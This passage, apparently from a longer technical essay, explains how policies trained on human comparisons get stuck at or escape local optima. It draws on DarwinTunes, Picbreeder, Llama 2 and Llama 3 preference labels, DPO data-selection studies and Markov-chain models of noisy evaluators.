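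At a local optimum, the same rule makes escape less likely, because it shortens the jumps after repeated failures as if the policy were close to the top of the only hill. Suppose again that the policy is at behaviour 2, with jumps of 6, one useful direction in 100 and an evaluator who makes no mistakes. If the jump size stayed at 6, the policy would escape after 100 comparisons on average. Under the version that counts ten trials at a time, the first ten failures cut the jump to 5.1 and the next ten cut it to 4.3, which is too short to cross the valley. The policy has an 82% chance of not having escaped by then. If it hasn't, every later candidate loses, so the jumps keep shrinking and the policy never leaves.

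The rule's designers also assumed that the computer knows which behaviour is better. With a human evaluator, a change too small to notice wins about half the time by chance, so the rule would make the changes larger again even though nothing had improved. Under the logistic formula, candidates that are worse by 1.4 still win a fifth of their comparisons, so the measured success rate could look ideal even if every win were the evaluator's mistake.

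Stagnation detection changes more features at a time when a search has gone long enough without finding an improvement, which is the opposite of what the one-fifth rule does. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines it with heavy-tailed mutation, which occasionally tries a large change even while the search is still mostly making small ones. The combination can outperform either method alone when several better solutions lie at the same distance.

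Trying large changes only after small ones have failed takes many human judgments. A behaviour with 20 features has 20 possible single changes and 190 possible pairs, so ruling out all of them before trying three changes at once takes at least 210 comparisons, and more if the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. When judgments are scarce, it is probably better to try a few large changes from the beginning.

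### Measuring the size of a change

All of these methods need a measure of how different two policies are. The distance between their parameters is easy to calculate but can be misleading. For example, doubling all the weights of the search rankers doesn't change any rankings.

Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* that two policies can take similar actions from moment to moment and still behave very differently overall. A robot that steers slightly further left at every step may end up in another room. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore summarise what a policy did in each run, for example by its final position, and compare the summaries.

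A policy may act differently each time, so the comparison uses each policy's whole distribution of summaries. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if both were heaps of earth. If one robot always stops at a certain point and another always stops three metres away, the distance is three metres.

The measured distance between two behaviours depends on how each is summarised. If the summary includes only the final position, two robots that reach the same spot have a distance of zero, even if one knocked over a lamp on the way. Pacchiano and colleagues used simple summaries from earlier research. For training on human judgments, the summary should reflect the differences that evaluators care about, but these are hard to specify in advance.

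A change of the same size in the settings can also have a larger effect on behaviour later in training than at the start. This probably explains most of the plateau in DarwinTunes, the experiment that bred loops of music using listeners' ratings.

### DarwinTunes and changes that were too large

New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* reports that MacCallum and his team began with two random loops and bred their descendants for 100 generations without selection to obtain a varied population. The program then kept up to 100 eight-second loops at a time. Website visitors heard them in random order and rated them from one to five without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had a rating, the program paired up the ten best, and each pair had four offspring. These 20 offspring replaced their parents and the other ten rated loops.

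All loops had four bars of four beats and used the Western twelve-tone scale. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that the team used artificial tones because listeners might have had strong feelings about real instruments, such as the accordion, which MacCallum said some people hate.

The program produced 50,480 loops and collected 85,533 ratings, so each loop received fewer than two on average. Selection still worked. By generation 100, the loops had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than a control population that reproduced without ratings.

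The team later had listeners rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole history of the experiment, to measure progress on a common scale. These ratings showed the plateau that began after about 600 generations. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, the two traits the team used to estimate where appeal would peak, levelled off at about the same time.

MacCallum and colleagues looked for the cause with the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. If z is the appeal of a loop, w is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference between the appeal of its offspring and its own, then:

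change in average appeal = covariance of w and z + average of (w × Δz)

The first term measures selection, and is positive when more appealing loops have more offspring. The second measures transmission, and is negative when offspring are less appealing than their parents. Suppose the loops that reproduce are 0.3 points better than the average loop. If their offspring lose 0.1 points, the population improves by 0.2 points per generation. If the offspring lose 0.3 points, the population does not improve, even though listeners are choosing as well as before. MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to transmission, which had become less faithful over time.

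The program mixed the parents' genes in the same way throughout. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, this mixing broke up good combinations of melody, bassline and rhythm. An offspring might receive two basslines, or two tunes. If a loop sounds good because several parts fit together, and each part comes from either parent at random, the chance that all of them come from the same parent is 50% for two parts and 6% for five. Mixing that had worked for simple early loops therefore changed the more complex ones too much.

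At behaviour 2 in the example, changes are too small to reach anything better. In DarwinTunes, they were probably too large to preserve what listeners had already selected. Both problems produce a plateau where most candidates are worse than the behaviour they came from. The one-fifth rule traps the policy at behaviour 2, but it would probably have helped DarwinTunes.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because offspring would also fall short of their parents at a local optimum, where most changes are for the worse. The main evidence against a local optimum is that the loops had not reached the estimated peak. But that estimate covers only two of a loop's many traits, so there could still be a valley between the loops and the peak that those two traits do not reveal.

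A more direct test would restart the search from the same population with smaller changes. If appeal rose again, the earlier changes were too large. If it stayed flat, and only large changes occasionally produced something better, a local optimum would be more likely. The team did alter the program on the website so that it mixed similar parts with each other, which should keep a bassline from replacing a melody. New Atlas reports this but gives no measurement of its effect.

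### Replies to the experiment

In *Adaptive walks on the fitness landscape of music*, a commentary in the same journal, Adami (2012) considered whether the loops had reached a peak or whether recombination kept breaking up traits that worked together. The BEACON Center, a research centre to which Adami belonged, favoured the second explanation in a summary. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity were highly correlated, and recombination was probably separating them.

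Recombination can be harmful, but Doerr and colleagues cite several proofs that it can speed up a search on jump functions. Suppose two parents each lack three of 20 necessary features, and no feature is missing from both. An offspring that takes each feature from a random parent has a 1 in 64 chance of having all 20, compared with about 1 in 4,700 for mutation at the best rate. This works because a feature is equally useful whichever parent it comes from. That isn't true of music, where how good a bassline is depends on the melody above it.

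Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that there is a limit to how far such a program can evolve. Much of what people value in Western music is how a composer arranges and transforms material over a long time, and an eight-second loop is too short for that. This would limit how good the loops could get even with a perfect search, but it doesn't explain why they stopped short of the estimated peak.

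Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that MacCallum and colleagues' experiment overstated the role of selection in real culture. They argued that MacCallum and colleagues had assumed that changes between generations are rare and random, whereas people often transform what they pass on, and in particular directions. They cited experiments in which volunteers learned an artificial language and passed it on to the next learner. Nobody selected the better versions, but the languages still acquired basic properties of real ones because of the way people learn.

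The word "rare" does not fit DarwinTunes well, since every offspring mixed two parents and the mixing seems to have been too disruptive. The point about randomness is stronger. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later discussion of musical change, takes the letter as a reason to consider the makers of music as well as its audience. A composer who replaces a bassline can rewrite the melody to match, so the new version may differ greatly from the old one and still work. Crossing valleys conflicts most with preserving what works when the changes are random. If the candidates come from someone who knows which parts belong together, the evaluator can compare behaviours that differ much more without rejecting nearly all of them.

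## What a judge can tell apart, and what mistakes do to the search

Changes can be larger when the method that proposes new behaviours preserves what already works. The smallest useful change depends on the judge, because when two behaviours look the same, the judge's choice between them is close to random.

### The smallest useful change

An evaluator's discrimination threshold is the difference in value at which the evaluator picks the better behaviour a chosen percentage of the time. A common choice is 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty. Under the logistic formula, this threshold is about 1.1 units of value.

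The perturbation needed to reach the judge's threshold is larger on gentler slopes. Between behaviours 6 and 10 in the landscape of eleven behaviours, value rises by 2 per step, so a change of 0.55 is enough. On a hill a tenth as steep, the change would have to be 5.5. The slope of a smooth hill approaches zero near the top, so the smallest noticeable change gets larger where the policy needs fine adjustments. If value falls off as the square of the distance from the peak, every behaviour within about 1.05 of the peak is within one threshold of the best value.

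This is why Takagi describes the optimum in interactive evolution as an area rather than a point. An area is enough for Takagi's example of a designer working on the next Toyota Camry, who wants several different cars that give the same general impression. But a witness assembling a picture of a suspect's face needs one particular face, so a wide area of indistinguishable results is a failure.

### How many judgments a small difference needs

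An evaluator can make up for a small difference by judging the same pair repeatedly, or several people can judge it and vote. If each judgment is right with probability p, the number needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately:

2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

When each judgment is right 75% of the time, the formula gives about 8 judgments, though the exact answer is 9 because an odd number avoids ties. At 55%, it gives about 270. The volunteers in the handover experiment recognised their own location setting 53% of the time. At that rate, a reliable vote would take about 750 judgments, but they gave about 19 for all five settings together.

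For small differences in value, p is roughly one half plus a quarter of the difference. The number of judgments needed per vote is then about 10.8 divided by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number. A difference of 0.2 takes 270 judgments and a difference of 0.1 takes 1,080.

On a steady slope, however, voting on every candidate takes far more judgments than acting on each judgment alone. Suppose value rises by 1 per unit of distance, each candidate is 0.1 away, uphill and downhill candidates are equally common, and the policy has to climb a distance of 4. With a vote of 1,080 judgments on each candidate, the climb takes about 96,000 judgments. If the policy acts on each judgment alone, it takes about 1,600. The policy then moves downhill almost as often as uphill, but most of the errors cancel out over many steps. This fits with simulations cited by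 Takagi, in which realistic fluctuations in people's ratings had little influence on the search.

### Graded labels in language-model training

Many developers of language models ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is, so they have measured how often people face close comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the model, and chose one. They then labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

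Meta trained reward models on these choices and tested how often they picked the same answer as the annotator. The table gives the results for two of the models, each on the kind of comparison it specialised in.

| Annotator's label | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

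In the lowest category, the reward models did little better than guessing. Part of the reason is that the annotators also agreed with one another less often when answers were similar. A reward model therefore can't be relied on to make fine distinctions that people fail to make.

Meta used the labels to add a margin to the reward model's training formula, which pushed the scores of two answers further apart when the annotator saw a larger difference between them. This raised average accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margin made the model slightly more accurate on the clearest pairs but less accurate on the closest ones.

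Near-ties became much more common over the 14 batches of data, as better models produced pairs of equally good answers. As a policy improves, the differences between its answers can therefore shrink towards the smallest the evaluator can detect. Its progress may then level off even if it hasn't reached a local optimum.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept four similar labels for the next generation, but trained only on pairs given one of the two labels for the largest differences. Meta also dropped the margin, which had made less difference as the data grew. Discarding close pairs removes many wrong verdicts, but also removes the small improvements that the loop depends on. Meta also obtained clear differences by comparing answers from different models, using harder prompts as the models improved, and letting annotators edit the winning answer to improve it further,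 which added candidates that the policy might never have produced.

More careful annotation does not eliminate ties. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each of about 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. They averaged the three judgments that agreed most, rounded the average, and left the pair out of reward-model training if the result was zero. The majority of three independent judgments is 95% reliable only if each is right about 87% of the time, so a panel of this size settles clear differences but not subtle ones.

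The labels don't have a fixed meaning. Annotators hired through one company mostly chose "better", while those hired through another to judge answers in languages other than English gave many more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the second group's prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. A developer who drops everything labelled "slightly better" may be filtering by company as much as by difference in quality.

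### Do close pairs or clear pairs teach more?

Research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) separates the effect of the quality gap between two answers from the effect of the better answer's quality. The experimenters trained an 8-billion-parameter model on several versions of the same dataset and measured its win rate, which is how often a language-model judge preferred its answers to a reference model's. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. Keeping the preferred answers and widening the gap with worse rejected answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

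This suggests that a small gap does little harm in itself. But a reward model ranked the answers in this experiment, so the labels were as consistent for close pairs as for clear ones. People make more mistakes on close pairs, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of those mistakes. The result also points to another drawback of small perturbations, which is that the winner can't be much better than the current policy if both behaviours resemble it.

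Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that close pairs did harm under DPO. They divided a common dataset into three groups by how far apart language models had rated the two answers, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the trained model performed. One likely reason is that two similar answers share most of their wording, so making the rejected answer less probable can also make the preferred one less probable than it was before training.

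The same pairs became useful when Pang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the preferred answer and ignored the rejected one. In both papers, a good answer can be worth learning from even when comparing it with a worse one adds little. This matters because close pairs are common. About half of the pairs in the two datasets that Pang and colleagues examined differed by less than one point.

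*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with a small "implicit reward gap" as the most informative. This gap measures how strongly an already trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the model it started from. A small gap means that training has not yet separated the two answers. A person may still find the difference obvious, so these are not necessarily pairs that are hard for people to judge.

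The DPO formula explains why such pairs can be valuable. Each pair affects the model in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(z)), where z measures how far the model has already moved towards the preferred answer. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that z is zero for every pair at the first update, so a clear difference in quality does not by itself give a pair more influence at the start. The influence falls from 0.5 when z is 0 to about 0.05 when z is 3. Pairs with a small z therefore change the model most, which is useful if their labels are correct. If the labels are close to random, different pairs pull the model in opposite directions, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) warns.

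Strict filtering can also discard most of the data. In the 2026 study, raising the minimum gap from one point to five reduced the number of usable pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. A moderate filter is probably best when labels are noisy and pairs are plentiful. There is less reason to filter when several careful evaluators have checked each pair.

### How mistakes can carry a policy across a valley

An evaluator's mistakes can also help a policy leave a local optimum. The policy has to move to worse behaviour before it can reach something better, and an evaluator who sometimes prefers the worse behaviour allows that move.

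Suppose that the policy moves all the way to any candidate that wins. Suppose also that the computer is as likely to propose y from x as to propose x from y, and that verdicts follow the logistic formula. The loop is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let w(x) be the share of time that the policy spends at behaviour x in the long run. These shares are stable if moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x:

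w(x) × P(y beats x) = w(y) × P(x beats y)

The chance of proposing the move is the same in both directions, so it cancels out. The logistic formula can be rewritten as:

P(y beats x) = exp(v(y)) / (exp(v(x)) + exp(v(y)))

Substituting this into the first equation gives w(x) × exp(v(y)) = w(y) × exp(v(x)). As long as some series of steps connects all the behaviours, the policy eventually leaves any local optimum and visits each behaviour x in proportion to exp(v(x)). A behaviour that is better by 1 gets 2.7 times as many visits, and one that is better by 7 gets about 1,100 times as many.

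This result comes from *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, in which Sanborn and Griffiths used it to study how people picture categories. They noticed that the acceptance formula in an existing statistical sampling method also describes human choices, so a person's choice can replace the computer's random decision.

They tested this on drawings of fish. Volunteers first learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, which could be any height. They then saw pairs of fish and chose the one from the farm. One fish in each pair was actually the current state of a chain, and the other was a proposed change. Each volunteer ran three chains from different starting heights, and the chains usually met after about 20 choices. From then on, the average height matched the average the volunteers had learned.

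The heights varied somewhat more than they should have, perhaps because people misperceived the fish or chose less sharply than the formula assumes. Sanborn and Griffiths also excluded eight of the 50 volunteers because their chains never met. So 80 choices were not always enough to reach the long-run result, even with one adjustable number and a single peak.

Researchers now use the same method on AI systems. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), a model that interprets images makes the choices, and the states it accepts show what it associates with a description.

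### How long the crossing takes

The long-run result doesn't say how soon a policy will leave a local optimum. In the landscape of eleven behaviours, let the policy start at behaviour 2, with candidates one step to the left or right. The average number of comparisons needed to get from x to x + 1 for the first time is:

(sum of exp(v) over behaviours 0 to x) / (exp(v(x)) × ½ × P(x + 1 beats x))

The four steps from 2 to 6 take 9.5, 33.2, 97.6 and 83.3 comparisons, or about 224 in total, including all the times the policy slips back and has to start again. Going on from 6 to 10 takes only another 23. Going back from 10 to 2 would take about 172,000, so the policy is very unlikely to lose the better behaviour soon.

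A more accurate evaluator makes the crossing much slower. Sanborn and Griffiths model accuracy with an exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying all differences in value by a constant. This constant is listed as sharpness in the table. At a sharpness of 0, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either option.

| Sharpness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate worse by 1 wins | 50% | 38% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
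| Average comparisons from 2 to 6 | 72 | 103 | 224 | 2,260 | 36,300 |
| Long-run share of time at behaviour 10 | 9% | 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

Tripling the evaluator's sharpness makes the crossing take about 160 times as long. The crossing is fastest when the evaluator chooses by coin toss, but the policy is then no more likely to stay at the best behaviour than at any of the other ten.

Majority votes also make a local optimum harder to escape. If three independent judgments decide every comparison, the policy needs about 690 comparisons to get from 2 to 6, or 2,070 judgments, compared with 224 when a single judgment decides. It would make more sense to use single judgments while the policy is exploring and majority votes to choose the best of the behaviours it finds.

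The wait for mistakes to carry the policy across a valley grows roughly exponentially with the valley's depth. This valley is 3 units deep, and one 10 units deep would take on the order of a thousand times as long to cross. The calculation also assumes that the policy moves all the way to the winner. In dueling bandit gradient descent, each step covers only a small fraction of the distance to the candidate, so the errors average out and the policy mostly follows the slope.

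The policy may also spend much of its time on bad behaviours because there are so many of them. It visits any one behaviour worth 10 about 22,000 times as often as any one worth 0, but if there are 22,000 behaviours worth 0 for each one worth 10, it spends equal time on the two groups. In a large neural network, most random changes do damage, so bad behaviours probably outnumber good ones by far more than that. An error-prone evaluator would then be more likely to let the policy get worse than to help it cross a valley.

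How often the policy visits a behaviour also depends on where the candidates come from. If the computer draws each candidate from a fixed source that produces behaviour x with probability r(x), the policy visits x in proportion to r(x) × exp(v(x)). A behaviour that the source rarely produces remains rare unless it is much better than the others.

### Evaluators with a consistent bias

Consistent mistakes change where a policy ends up, unlike random ones, which let it move in any direction. Suppose an evaluator overrates behaviour x by b(x), for example by giving long answers more credit than they would get on reflection. The policy then visits x in proportion to exp(v(x) + b(x)). It climbs v + b exactly as it would climb the true values v, and more verdicts from the same evaluator only make it climb more reliably. Such a bias can remove a local optimum by raising the valley between it and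 a better behaviour, but it can just as easily create one.

An evaluator can also be biased towards the incumbent. If the evaluator gives the incumbent a head start of 1 unit in every comparison, crossing from 2 to 6 takes about 830 comparisons instead of 224. This bias is relatively easy to prevent. Sanborn and Griffiths did not label the two fish and randomly put the current one on the left or the right, so the volunteers could not tell which was which.

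Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, calculate how much misperception a learning procedure can tolerate. They add an error term to the difference in value before applying the link function, and define C as the total size of these errors over all T comparisons. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's total regret grows at least in proportion to the larger of C and √T. If the errors never get smaller, C grows in proportion to T, so the worst-case average regret per comparison never falls to zero.

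For dueling bandit gradient descent with its standard settings, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) + T^(1/4) × C. Misperception therefore doesn't worsen the rate as long as C grows no faster than √T. Ignoring constants, that allows a total error of about 1,000 units in a million comparisons, or an average of 0.001 per comparison. This condition is easier to meet if evaluators learn what they want as they see more examples, which Cheng and colleagues consider realistic. Other settings make the procedure more tolerant of error but slower to learn. The analysis assumes a landscape with a single hill, where misperception can only do harm.

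### Evaluators who never choose the clearly worse behaviour

The crossing depends on the evaluator sometimes preferring a noticeably worse behaviour, which people may never do when the difference is obvious. If an evaluator never prefers a behaviour that is worse by 1 or more, but otherwise follows the logistic formula, a policy taking steps of 1 stays at behaviour 2 permanently.

Smaller steps can help here. If value changes linearly between the whole-numbered behaviours, a step of half the size lowers value by only 0.5, which is too small a decline for the evaluator to reject consistently. The policy then gets from 2 to 6 in about 615 comparisons, although the total decline of 3 along the way would be obvious in a direct comparison. The same errors could gradually make a good policy worse, so it is worth occasionally comparing the current policy with a much earlier one.

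Lapses caused by fatigue or inattention have the opposite effect because they can let even a clearly worse behaviour win. With the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, the crossing takes about 5,050 comparisons instead of 36,300 for the evaluator with a sharpness of 3. In the long run, the policy still spends about 94% of its time at behaviour 10. Lapses help in this example because each candidate is only one step away. When candidates can be arbitrarily bad, an evaluator who lapses is as likely to approve a ruined policy as a slightly worse one.

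Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, study an evaluator who always picks the behaviour with the higher reward. This evaluator can still misjudge which policy is better, because a policy may behave differently each time and the evaluator sees only a sample. Suppose one policy always earns 1 point and another earns 100 points once in a hundred runs and 0.9 points otherwise. The second earns almost 1.9 points on average, but it loses 99% of comparisons between single runs.

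Errors of this kind consistently favour the safe policy over the one with rare large successes. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the evaluator compare batches of runs and judge their average quality. In this example, the better policy wins more than half of its comparisons once each batch contains 69 runs.

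## Better plans whose first steps look worse

An evaluator can judge every comparison correctly and still keep a policy from reaching a much better plan. This happens when the parts of the plan help only in combination, and random changes rarely produce all of them at once. Someone who types quickly with two fingers gets slower when they first switch to ten, so a judge who compared the two methods that day would choose two fingers.

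A landscape is deceptive if following improvements leads away from the best behaviour. A stepping stone is an intermediate behaviour that leads to a better one, whether or not it is good itself. In a deceptive landscape, judges tend to rate the stepping stones to the best behaviour as worse than the alternatives.

### A chain that pays only at the far end

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, illustrate the problem with a row of positions. Suppose there are five, and each run lasts 20 periods. The system starts at position 1, on the far left. In each period it pays 1 if it is at position 1, 2 if it is at positions 2 to 4, and nothing at position 5. It then moves one position left or right, or stays where it is if it is already at that end. The policy sets the direction for each position. (Bhandari and Russo allow any number of positions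 and give later costs less weight.)

A policy that always moves left stays at position 1 and receives a total penalty of 20. One that always moves right receives a total penalty of 7, with 1 at the start, 2 at each of the three middle positions, and nothing afterwards. The table shows what happens if the policy switches from moving left to moving right one position at a time.

| Positions where the policy moves right | None | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
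|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 20 | 30 | 39 | 39 | 23 | 7 |

After the first switch, the system goes back and forth between positions 1 and 2. After four, it reaches position 5 but immediately turns back, so it still does worse than it did at the start. Only the fifth switch makes the plan worthwhile. A correct evaluator therefore rejects the first switch, and always moving left is a local optimum.

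Switching any one of positions 2 to 5 on its own changes nothing, because the system never reaches them. The evaluator sees two identical runs and has to pick one at random. If the policy adopts whichever candidate wins, these settings drift at random until eventually all four point right. A candidate that switches position 1 then wins its comparison. With one randomly chosen switch per candidate and an otherwise faultless evaluator, this takes about 133 comparisons on average. With ten positions it takes about 6,500, so random drift helps only with short plans.

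### Starting from later positions

The policy no longer gets stuck if some training runs start further along the chain. From position 5, always moving left brings a total penalty of 22 over 20 periods, while staying there brings none, so the evaluator immediately approves switching to staying. From position 4, moving right then brings a penalty of 2 instead of 23. Each change is an improvement by itself, so the policy can work backwards in this way to position 1, where moving right now brings a penalty of 7 instead of 20.

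Bhandari and Russo prove a general version. If the policy can set its action probabilities separately in each of finitely many situations, and training starts from all the situations that matter, every stationary point is a global optimum. This is much stronger than the guarantees for general landscapes, where a stationary point can be a poor local optimum. But trainers must be able to start the system in those situations, which is easy in a simulator and harder if nobody has yet found the far end of the chain.

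The policy also has to be flexible enough. Another of their examples has only two positions. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The policy has a single setting θ, the probability of choosing right, which applies at both positions. In the long run, the average cost per period is:

1 + 2θ − 3θ²

The cost is 1 when θ is 0 and 0 when θ is 1, but it rises to 1.33 at θ = 1/3 and doesn't fall below 1 until θ exceeds 2/3. A policy that always chooses left is therefore stuck unless a perturbation changes θ by more than 2/3. Varying the starting position doesn't help, because it doesn't affect the long-run average. Varied starting positions may not get a neural network out of a local optimum either, because it uses the same weights in many situations.

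### Why the slope almost vanishes in a long chain

A policy that sometimes moves right by chance can, in principle, discover that the far end is better. But the evidence becomes extremely weak as the chain gets longer. Suppose that reaching the end takes n moves to the right in a row, and that the policy makes them with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The chance of getting there is:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

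Raising q₁ by a small amount raises the system's chance of arriving by that amount times the product of the other moves' probabilities. If there are ten moves and each has a probability of 1/4, the system arrives about once in 1,050,000 runs. Raising q₁ from 0.25 to 0.35 improves this to about once in 750,000. No evaluator would notice that improvement, but the added loss from leaving position 1 shows up right away, so the slope points left.

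*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a formal result for a similar chain, with four possible actions in each state and a reward only at the end. There are H + 2 states. If H is large enough and the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the length of the gradient is at most:

(1/3)^(H/4)

When H is 600, the bound on the gradient is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's total reward is at least 75 points below the best possible. The bound applies to the exact gradient, so more data alone would not solve the problem. Many of the higher derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, are just as small. A search that stops at a flat spot would therefore stop at this policy.

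The theorem applies only to methods that look for a small gradient. Algorithms that explore the states systematically can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

### Better now or a more promising start

Whether an evaluator helps a policy escape the local optimum depends on which question the evaluator is asked: "Which behaviour is better now?" or "Which is the more promising start?" The second requires judging what each behaviour could lead to. Suppose the system in the five-position chain has just made its first move and 19 periods remain.

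| | Stayed at position 1 | Moved to position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next period | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of all 19 periods if the policy moves left from now on | 19 | 20 |
| Cost of all 19 periods if every later move is the best possible | 7 | 6 |

An evaluator who judges only present merit prefers staying. Considering long-term consequences does not change this preference if the evaluator assumes that the policy will keep moving left. The evaluator prefers moving right only if they consider what a better policy could do from position 2.

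From positions 3, 4 and 5, the lowest possible remaining costs are 4, 2 and 0. Each further move to the right therefore also wins its comparison, so the plan no longer includes steps that look worse. The policy can learn the plan one position at a time, starting from the left, even if it has never reached the far end.

However, the evaluator needs to know that the free position exists and is close enough to make going right worthwhile. With N positions, reaching it costs 2N − 3, so over 20 periods going right is worthwhile with 11 positions but not with 12. If the last position costs 2 like the others, going right costs 39 instead of 20. An evaluator who wrongly believes in a free position would steer the policy towards that higher cost, and asking more people with the same belief would not help.

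Christiano and colleagues' evaluators knew that the point of Enduro was to pass cars, so they rewarded any progress toward passing one. But people who compare behaviours often don't know what the best one looks like. They can still judge which behaviour is better now, but their judgments of which is more promising are partly guesses.

### Picbreeder and the Skull

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016, is the best-known case of step-by-step human selection achieving a lot without a plan. A small neural network drew each picture by converting each point's coordinates and distance from the centre into a colour or a shade of grey. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding a node or a connection. Visitors could publish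 pictures they liked, and others could continue breeding from them.

Most sessions were short. Earle and colleagues report a median of 11 generations and a mean of 22, though one lasted 765. Visitors built on one another's pictures, so a line of descent could continue for many more generations than one person would have the patience for.

The most famous result is a picture of a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace it back through 74 generations, including pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, none of which resembles a skull. Visitors chose these pictures because they liked them for their own sake, so the pictures survived without anyone knowing what they would lead to.

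One visitor produced a picture of an eye in 12 generations, and roughly the first seven look nothing like an eye. New visitors with no particular picture in mind often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, usually by continuing from somebody else's picture. Those who wanted to make something specific, such as a butterfly, often found the site frustrating.

### Breeding toward a finished picture

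Woolley and Stanley then tested whether the same algorithm could find such pictures again when given them as goals. They chose six targets and replaced the human visitors with a formula that scored each picture by its resemblance to the target. The formula compared the brightness of every pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and a run succeeded if it produced a picture that scored above 0.75.

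Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. Each generation had 150 pictures instead of 15, so a full run produced about 4.5 million pictures. The line of descent that led to the Skull had taken 74 rounds of choosing among 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures in all.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
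|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The formula worked in 19 of 20 runs when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simplest target and left only five weights to adjust. It worked less well when the search also had to find the structure.

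They argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made the search do worse. The early ancestors of the Eye don't look like an eye, so an accurate measure would give them low scores and the search would discard them. In the one successful Eye run, the intermediate pictures did resemble the target, and the search took about 400 times as many generations as the original. It had improved the picture by adding a little structure at a time, which also explains why the successful networks were larger than they needed to be.

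The Warp had taken only five generations on Picbreeder, but none of the 20 runs that selected for resemblance to the finished picture followed that short path.

### Problems with the comparison

The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a finished result can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there. It is weaker evidence about human judgments of which behaviour is slightly better, because the images were scored by a formula. A person breeding toward a skull might recognise that a symmetrical shape with two dark spots is a useful start, even if few of its pixels match. Woolley and Stanley think that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, but they base this on experience with the site, not a controlled test.

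The visitors also had different goals. One person might like a picture as a doughnut, and the next might see the beginnings of a face in it. The value landscape changed with each visitor, so a picture at a local optimum for one person could be on a slope for another. This probably helped a great deal, but it is less useful to a developer who needs a robot to walk, because the robot's final behaviour has to be good by one particular standard, whereas any interesting picture counted as a success on Picbreeder.

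There is also a selection effect, because all the targets were pictures that the system had already produced. A lottery always produces a winning number, but it is very unlikely to produce last week's number again. If the visitors had started over without a goal, they would probably never have arrived at the same skull either. The 20 failures therefore don't show that aiming at the Skull makes it less likely to appear. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm found the Skull only once, but reply that the site's real achievement was to produce interesting pictures repeatedly. This is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it doesn't explain how to reach a specific goal.

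The 1,110 pictures also make the human search look more efficient than it was, because they leave out every unsuccessful line of descent. Earle and colleagues count 9,758 published pictures. If each took a session of average length, visitors saw about 3.2 million pictures. That is the same order of magnitude as in one automated run, although the visitors found thousands of interesting pictures.

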